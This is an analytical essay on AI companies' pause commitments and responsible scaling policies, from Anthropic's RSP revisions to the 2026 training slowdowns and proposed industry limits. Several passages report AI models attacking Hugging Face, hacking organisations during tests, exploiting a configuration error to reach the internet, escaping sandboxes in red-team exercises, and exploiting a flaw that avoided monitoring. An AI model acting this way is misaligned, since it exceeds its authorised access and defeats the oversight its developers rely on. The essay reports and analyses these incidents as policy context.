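Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels, each listing the safeguards needed for models of a certain ability, such as protection against theft. If Anthropic became able to train a more dangerous model before the safeguards were ready, it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models." According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, this was a commitment to pause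 development as well as release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

OpenAI similarly promised in December 2023, in its first Preparedness Framework, not to develop a model further if the risk remained "critical" after safeguards.

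In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now known as Z.ai. Each company would decide which risks it considered intolerable and publish a framework for avoiding them. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risks below its own thresholds.

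The Seoul commitments had no exception for competition, but they had no means of enforcement. Mistral and Zhipu missed the deadline to publish their frameworks.

Anthropic's promise to pause was less absolute than its own summary suggested, because it allowed for competition from the beginning. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. By version 2.2 of its policy, it had widened the exception in a footnote. Anthropic could now lower its required safeguards if any other developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the American government to act.

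### Loosening safeguards when a rival has none

In April 2025 OpenAI added a similar exception to its Preparedness Framework. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change, and judge that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its own safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

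In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind presented some safeguards as recommendations to the whole industry, because they would do much less good if only some companies used them. It warned that its own adoption might depend on whether other companies adopted similar safeguards.

These exceptions rely on *marginal risk*, the risk that a company adds to what others already impose. The argument works best for misuse. If a terrorist can already get help with a weapon from a rival's unguarded model, refusing the same help achieves little.

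A rival's recklessness is a much weaker excuse for loosening safeguards when the danger is losing control of a model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rival's AI has a 30% chance of causing a disaster, and that loosening a company's safeguards would raise its own independent chance from 15% to 20%. Without the rival, the total risk would rise by 5 percentage points. With the rival, it would rise by 3.5 points, from 40.5% to 44%. The rival's presence therefore reduces the added risk by less than a third.

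OpenAI's requirement to stay stricter than the rival is a weak limit if the rival has almost no safeguards. OpenAI and every other company with the same clause could lower their safeguards to just above the rival's, so one reckless company could lower standards across the industry. The condition about overall risk should prevent the worst of this, but OpenAI judges whether it has met that condition.

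### Anthropic's new policy of February 2026

Anthropic replaced its policy with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what the company planned to do regardless of its rivals from stronger measures that it thought the whole industry should take. Anthropic wrote of the stronger measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

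Anthropic's main reason was a version of the replacement argument. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace," and the more careful ones could no longer do useful safety work. The company acknowledged that this had not happened yet, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in its announcement. It said the old policy had pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but the thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The company had supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous,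 and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

Anthropic thought this uncertainty weakened its case for asking other companies and governments to act. The American government had also moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness than safety. Finally, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

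These are good reasons to doubt that others would have joined Anthropic in a pause, but they don't show that Anthropic couldn't have kept its promise, since a company can always decline to train a model. If the necessary safeguards were impossible, the old policy would have required Anthropic to stop, perhaps for years, and it was no longer willing to commit to stopping alone. The ambiguity of the thresholds is a better reason to think the promise couldn't be kept, because a company may not know when such a promise applies. But Anthropic had dealt with this before by adopting the stricter safeguards whenever it was unsure.

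Anthropic retained some promises to delay in an appendix about competitors. These promises depend on whether a company has a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promised |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" |
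| Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay covers the situation that worried Anthropic, a close race with at least one careless rival. Anthropic also did not define how many months would make a lead significant. The condition for the second promise is hard to meet because every relevant competitor must be safe. If there were four, and each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, there would be only a 41% chance that all four met it.

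The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reported that Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable one. The actual exception is wider, because the promise to pause lapses whenever Anthropic lacks clear evidence that nobody else is close, even if no competitor has released anything.

The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to quietly use its rivals as a reason to proceed. If the company considers the industry's overall risk high but goes ahead partly because others are also creating risk, it must explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must both approve the report.

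Press coverage focused on the dropped promise. Semafor's headline was "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and Transformer called its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on and had made it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. In a second article, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments." He also cited the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who thought Anthropic's experiment in governing itself would largely have failed if the company did not follow its own recommendations for the industry even while it was ahead.

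### Revisions since February

On 2 April Anthropic published version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* after readers had asked about unclear wording. Anthropic (2026) explained that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. In version 3.4, dated 8 July, the company said it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the policy's appendix did not cover. Outsiders can infer something about Anthropic's intentions from this wording, but it does not commit the company to anything.

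Anthropic also changed the threshold for calling a model highly capable, on which both promises to delay depend. In April it specified that AI progress itself had to double, and that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. In July it added that the threshold would not count as crossed if overall progress was steady or slowing, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize."

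Anthropic and its outside reviewers then found it hard to say whether the company had crossed the threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

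On 10 November Anthropic told investors in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. This may satisfy the first half of the promise to delay when it is in the lead, but the second half looks much harder. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart." If he is right, Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence that no competitor is close.

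Both companies planned further changes. Anthropic was considering an update to keep humans in control of how it develops frontier models, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. In August 2026, OpenAI announced stronger safeguards in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. It was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That article describes plans for closer monitoring and earlier safeguards, but not what OpenAI would do with the competitor clause.

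### Two companies that never pause

An invented example shows how two promises to pause can keep each other from taking effect. Two companies, Alder and Birch, are developing the same dangerous technology at the same speed, and Alder is three months ahead. Both would prefer a joint pause to a race, but neither wants to pause alone. Each promises to pause if it has a lead of at least six months or if the other pauses first.

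Alder's lead is only three months and Birch has not paused, so Alder continues. Birch has no lead and Alder has not paused, so Birch continues too. A month later, both have advanced by a month and Alder's lead is still three months. They can go on like this until one of them causes a disaster, and neither will have broken its promise. The danger may grow enormously in the meantime, but that doesn't change when either company must pause.

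Either company could end the deadlock by pausing before it had to, since the other would then be obliged to follow. But if Alder paused and Birch broke its promise, Alder would lose its whole lead in three months, so Alder would pause first only if it trusted Birch to keep its word. Mowshowitz's complaint about broken promises matters because a company that drops one promise to pause makes it riskier for a rival to rely on the next.

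If the two companies change the clause so that each must pause whenever the other does, neither has to go first any more. But both can still race forever without breaking their promises, so they also need to agree on a date to pause.

Two companies could each sign an agreement to pause and leave it with an outside evaluator. If only one signs, it remains free to race, so signing first doesn't put it at a disadvantage. Once both have signed, the evaluator sets a date for both to stop training more capable models. Evaluators inside each company then check that it has stopped. If either company is still training, the other can resume immediately.

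| Each company promises to pause | Can both keep racing without breaking the promise? | Can they pause without one going first? |
|---|---|---|
| If the other pauses first | Yes | No |
| Whenever the other pauses | Yes | Yes, if they manage to choose the same moment |
| On a set date, once both have signed | No, once both have signed | Yes |

The longer the evaluators take to detect cheating, the more Alder risks. If they catch Birch after two weeks, Alder's lead falls from three months to two and a half. If they take four months, Birch will be a month ahead. The companies must also agree on what would end the pause, such as an evaluator's finding that both have adequate safeguards.

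The agreement preserves Alder's three-month lead. Birch accepts this in the example because it prefers a joint pause to a race, but a real company in second place might want to catch up before agreeing to pause, as governments that were behind often did in nuclear negotiations.

Anthropic's appendix would not solve the problem even if its closest rival adopted the same text. If the two companies were three months apart, probably neither would have a significant lead. Each would then have to match the other's precautions only once the other could show that it had contained catastrophic risk. Until one of them could show this, neither would have to delay.

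### Whether a weaker promise is better

Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change at Anthropic but did not work there when it made the original promise, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Mowshowitz describes him as preferring ambitious goals. The case for this view is that recruits, customers and governments make plans based on a company's promises. If Anthropic was never going to pause alone in a close race, it was better for them to learn this in February 2026 than during a crisis. Despite his criticism, Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for admitting it in advance.

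The objection is that a pause is most valuable when a model is dangerous and its safeguards are not ready. Competition is likely to be intense then, because a model with dangerous abilities will usually have valuable ones too. If a company can drop its pause because rivals are close, it has promised to hold back mainly when doing so would do little harm to its competitive position.

The defence is convincing about honesty, but the objection is stronger on safety, because accurately forecasting that a company will keep going doesn't make its models less dangerous. The old promise might have affected Anthropic's decision even if the company was unlikely to keep it in full, because breaking it publicly would have been embarrassing and employees could have held their leaders to it. Anthropic gave up that pressure before the situation it feared had arisen.

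Instead of either policy, Anthropic could have admitted that it would not pause alone and offered to pause on the same date as named rivals, with outside evaluators checking all of them. If the rivals had refused, Anthropic would have lost almost nothing. Version 3.0 recommends that outside bodies govern every frontier developer, but it does not make this offer.

Companies may also do more than they have promised. In November 2026, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nothing in the appendix appears to have required the delay.

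## The AI slowdowns of 2026 and the response of rivals

Anthropic's six-week delay was the latest of several slowdowns in 2026. From July onwards, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training and held back models while competing for the same customers, and leaders of both companies asked the rest of the industry to slow down with them. Several of the stops followed accidents, which makes them weaker evidence about restraint than voluntary stops, because a company that has just lost control of its models may have little choice.

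### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause lasted two weeks and covered reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for success) on models the company was preparing for release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, to customers on 3 September.

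Anthropic also stopped some work that summer, after disclosing that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

In September an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. Some used previously unknown software flaws to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)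 reports that the company fixed the flaws and barred internet access before it resumed training. Even a short pause can therefore lead to useful repairs, though OpenAI itself decided when they were good enough.

OpenAI also dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model fell short at "staying within scope and authorization". It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November, about seven weeks after news of the decision. Holding back one version does not seem to have left OpenAI behind. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on one test at a twentieth of the cost. It was also OpenAI's first public model rated "high" for its ability to speed up AI development.

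Anthropic's delay of 30 November was different because, according to Amodei, no actual or suspected incident prompted it. The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage in building a language model, when it learns to predict huge amounts of text. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

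UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes how Anthropic was using the delay. Dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. The company was training sensitive models on isolated computers to make their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) harder to steal. It had also fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. Smaller-scale research continued, and Amodei expected it to make up for part of the delay.

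Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It adopted an experimental rule to wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

| Company and date | What it stopped | For how long | What prompted it |
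|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models for release | Two weeks | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks | Followed break-ins by its models |
| OpenAI, September | Training of its most capable models | 11 days | A model reached the internet |
| OpenAI, autumn | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, with a successor seven weeks later | Disappointing test results |
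| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic, November | Use of new frontier models in capabilities research | 14 days per model | No incident, according to Anthropic |

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race. A delay that long would use up half of a three-month lead. METR had estimated that Anthropic's speed had doubled, so six weeks without progress would lose as much progress as about 12 weeks would have a year earlier. The actual loss is smaller because only one training run stopped. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November. The delay will not affect what customers can buy until the next model would have been ready.

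Anthropic may have given up more with a delay earlier in the year. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as writing in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead."

### Proposals to slow everyone down

Calls for a general slowdown had been building for months. Employees of AI companies published a letter on the subject in July. On 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published *An Alien Mind*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes it as a plea for extreme caution, and for voluntary slowdowns until companies had shared safety standards. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff days later that the company might coordinate a voluntary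 pause with its rivals.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down at that moment. One was the Hugging Face attack. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build more capable AI, which then helps build its successor. He thought this had drastically sped up progress since about the summer.

Amodei had not supported the six-month pause that critics proposed in 2023, because he could not see what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 could not deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way, so using them to study how to control dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, models could do these things, and researchers could learn a great deal from them. He thought that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could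 greatly reduce the danger.

This is a reasonable answer to people who ask why he changed his mind. But it also means the best time to slow down is shortly before the danger becomes serious, when companies have the most to gain by continuing and may misjudge how much time they have left.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Then companies in democracies would agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked AI progress. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries. Companies and governments could take the steps in a different order.

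In his November essay, Amodei turned this into five principles for American legislation:

- Companies would assess the risks before training a model or using it internally, not just before selling it, and would publicly report serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and a regulator could block a release.
- Independent evaluators would work inside the companies.
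- Companies would wait before using a new model to build the next one.
- The government would block the training or release of models that passed certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match.

He wanted Congress to treat these rules as a minimum, leaving states free to be stricter and AI companies liable for harm caused by carelessness.

The waiting period is the most original of these ideas. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan blog post, reports that Amodei compared the waiting period to a nuclear reactor's control rod and wanted the law to require 60 to 90 days of waiting, which a qualified agency could extend.

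Suppose the company's first new model takes 100 days to build, and each later one takes half as long as the one before because better AI is doing the work. Ten generations would take about 200 days. A rule requiring a 14-day wait between generations would raise that to 326 days, and a 60-day wait would raise it to 740. The faster AI improves itself, the larger the share of the total time spent waiting, so the rule matters most when recursive self-improvement is strongest.

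The example exaggerates the effect, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait. Still, a wait of 60 to 90 days would be a serious restriction. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days apart. If it finished training new models at that rate, each might be barred from helping to build a better one for most or all of its time as the company's best model.

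Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts safety research, but Tech Trenches objects that the company decides for itself what counts. Safety research is hard to separate from other research, since a better way of training models to follow instructions may make them both safer and more useful.

Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the principles but doubts they would have much force. He asks who would audit the risk assessments and decide whether they were good enough. He thinks a company could fill in the forms without reducing the risk. He notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with a California law and kept a separate one for real use.

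### OpenAI's thresholds

Pachocki made a different proposal on 22 November. He wanted companies to agree on a level of capability that none of them would pass until they could understand and monitor AI better. To measure capability, he suggested using perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. If a model gives the correct token probability p each time, then over N tokens its log-perplexity is

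−(1/N) × the sum of ln p

so a lower number means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured this on parts of its own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%.

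Small improvements in this number have come with large changes in ability. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw major new abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics. At about 0.76, a model began to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki expects more such abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, where the typical probability is about 50%, but does not know what they will be. He also thinks that AI could help produce a flood of improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that safety research is unlikely to keep up.

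Pachocki himself listed several weaknesses of the measure. Companies test on different text, so one company's 0.75 may not be comparable to another's. Techniques used after pretraining can make a model more capable without changing its score. A company could therefore stay within the limit while making its models more dangerous, so he wanted other measures as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is still much better than counting computing power, because much recent progress comes from using it more efficiently.

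Altman backed the idea, but Pachocki had not said what the first limit should be or when it should start, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the idea.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, widened the proposal on 30 November, a few hours after Amodei's second essay. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they argue that AI should give people more power, and that this is a reason both to keep building it and to limit how far superintelligence can surpass people. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the two men want companies to agree on these limits and have safeguards ready before each advance.

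OpenAI's limits would work much like Amodei's fifth principle, but unlike his waiting period, which slows companies down even if nobody knows which level of capability is dangerous. A threshold lets companies go as fast as they like until they reach it. It also stops the leader first and lets the others catch up, whereas the leader probably stays ahead if every company has to wait equally long.

### What the rivals said and did

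Of Anthropic's rivals, OpenAI did the most in response to Amodei's September essay. Altman agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. OpenAI then paused training because a model had reached the internet, not because Anthropic had asked. It published its perplexity figures, which gave rivals useful information about its progress, in the hope of making an agreement easier. But it also released GPT-6.2 Astra five days before Pachocki proposed a common limit.

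Google signed the White House's voluntary accord on AI safety on 29 September, along with Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The next day it announced Gemini 4 Argon, which only some users could try at first. Freedom Bunker says that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google executive Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker is a weak source, but if it is right, Google did not slow its releases in the ten weeks after Amodei's essay.

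Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested in September that the industry did not need a general slowdown. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026), he pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its own models. His position is coherent, since he could think companies should hold back unsafe models case by case without wanting every company to slow down.

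Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" after the September essay. xAI had released Grok 4.6 in August, and by December Gray Swan was testing Grok 4.7. A company can easily endorse a slowdown for everyone if it expects no agreement to be reached, especially if it is behind, since a common limit would stop its rivals first.

Chinese developers also continued to release models. In September, Xiaomi introduced a series and said its strongest model was ahead of other freely downloadable ones, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

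These releases are weak evidence of how rivals responded, because the companies probably started training most of the models before Amodei's essay appeared. A company that decided in September to slow down might still have released several models by November. Even in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. Whether Google, Meta or xAI delayed a large training run would be better evidence, but outsiders could not see that.

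It is too early to judge how rivals have responded to Anthropic's November delay. Anthropic did not plan to start pretraining until January, and rivals had only had days to react when the first analyses appeared. If a rival delays one of its own runs in 2027 without having had an accident, that would be the first clear sign that one AI company's voluntary restraint had spread to another.

### The safest country

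Amodei rejects a full pause as "infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include AI's great benefits and his belief that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is the safest-developer belief applied to nations. He estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones.

A six-week delay would use up between 12% and 23% of such a lead, so the fear of China is not a strong argument against the delay. But Amodei also says that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. If American companies alone slowed down, a one-year delay would use up the whole lead, and a two-year delay would put the United States well behind. So he needs China either to slow down too or to fall further behind. This is presumably why he supports both coordination with China and strict controls on selling it advanced chips.

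The two halves of this policy conflict, because a country is less likely to agree to a common slowdown with a rival that is also trying to hold back its technology. Stalin's government objected to the American plan for nuclear control because the plan would have left the Americans ahead, and the Chinese government could make the same objection to Amodei's plan. The United States could respond by offering to relax some chip controls in return for verifiable limits, but it would then have to rely on verification instead of its lead.

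Mowshowitz thinks the United States has a larger lead than Amodei suggests, especially if American companies slowed down and Chinese ones had to advance the frontier themselves. He supports three bills to tighten chip controls. He also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. If Amodei said yes, his main objection to a pause would be that rivals might not keep to it, a problem better verification could help address. Otherwise, he would want to continue AI development even without a Chinese threat.

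President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying in late September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026). On the 29th he signed the accord with the six companies. He called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. His government also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The hotline could help in a crisis, but it does not limit what either country builds.

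### Agreements that may be illegal or invisible

Companies that want to slow down together may not be legally free to agree to it. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade, and a court might view a joint promise to train smaller models or release them later as such an agreement. Amodei writes only that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support. Altman's idea of a joint voluntary pause would face this problem most directly.

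A company can still delay its own models, as Anthropic did, or publish figures that help others decide whether to follow, as OpenAI did. Congress could also require every frontier developer to wait, or explicitly permit safety agreements. That is a good reason to legislate, but restraint would then depend on a government whose president has rejected it.

Hidden progress is a harder problem. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day when pretraining begins. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would use its computers for later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic's public claim were false, an employee would probably expose it.

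Anthropic stated in its prospectus of 26 October, filed before it sold its shares, that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month". Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But the prospectus does not show how much computing power the delay freed for other work.

Embedded evaluators are supposed to fill this gap. Amodei wants them to report incidents, check that companies keep their promises, and examine training methods as well as finished models. He compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. But Mowshowitz found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had yet given evaluators all the access it had promised.

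Partial access has still been useful. In October METR and another research group, Redwood Research, described a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times. They found several vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to avoid monitoring for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

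Checking a pause may also require less access than checking whether a model is safe. An evaluator would need to know which large training runs were under way and what the company's computers were doing, but not how its algorithms worked. Anthropic could ask evaluators to confirm in January that the run had not started early. Their confirmation would give rivals a reason to believe the delay had happened, though it would not prove that the delay made anyone safer.

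### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics have long accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that favour it. Albergotti's *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, accused the company of "regulatory capture", or seeking to bend regulation to its own advantage. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that Amodei's call for mandatory testing would bring more such accusations. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, repeated the charge after the November essay. Freedom Bunker quotes him as arguing that only companies with armies of lawyers could follow such rules, so the leaders would write them and then shut everyone else out. He added that Amodei had not explained who would keep the regulators honest.

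Albergotti thinks that Anthropic's leaders sincerely fear AI. That may well be true, but sincere people can also propose rules that benefit them, so the effects of the rules matter more than the leaders' sincerity. Limits on training at the frontier would hardly affect a small company that builds products on existing models. A newcomer trying to reach the frontier would have to pay for evaluators and audits, but that cost is small beside the billions it would need for computers. Le Pogam's point about regulators is stronger, because an agency that can extend a waiting period indefinitely could use that power to favour one company.

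Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who makes nearly the opposite complaint. Shapira grants that Anthropic's staff are worried, but argues that a company that warns about AI while building it makes it seem acceptable for anyone to build it. A six-week slowdown does not resolve this objection, since Anthropic still intends to build the next model.

The timing of the November essay has also raised suspicions. Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November, and Amodei announced the delay 11 days later. The shares rose 15.9% that day. Tech Trenches notes that in October the company had described the same delay to investors as a risk, and then presented it to the public as leadership on safety.

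But investors had been able to read about the delay for a month, so the announcement seems unlikely to have been a trick to sell them shares. As Tech Trenches acknowledges, some funds also had to buy shares that day because an important index was adding Anthropic at the close of trading. The price therefore gives little evidence about Amodei's motives. It does suggest that a frontier company can announce a six-week delay for safety without investors punishing it, and that its rivals may have less to fear from a short delay than they think.
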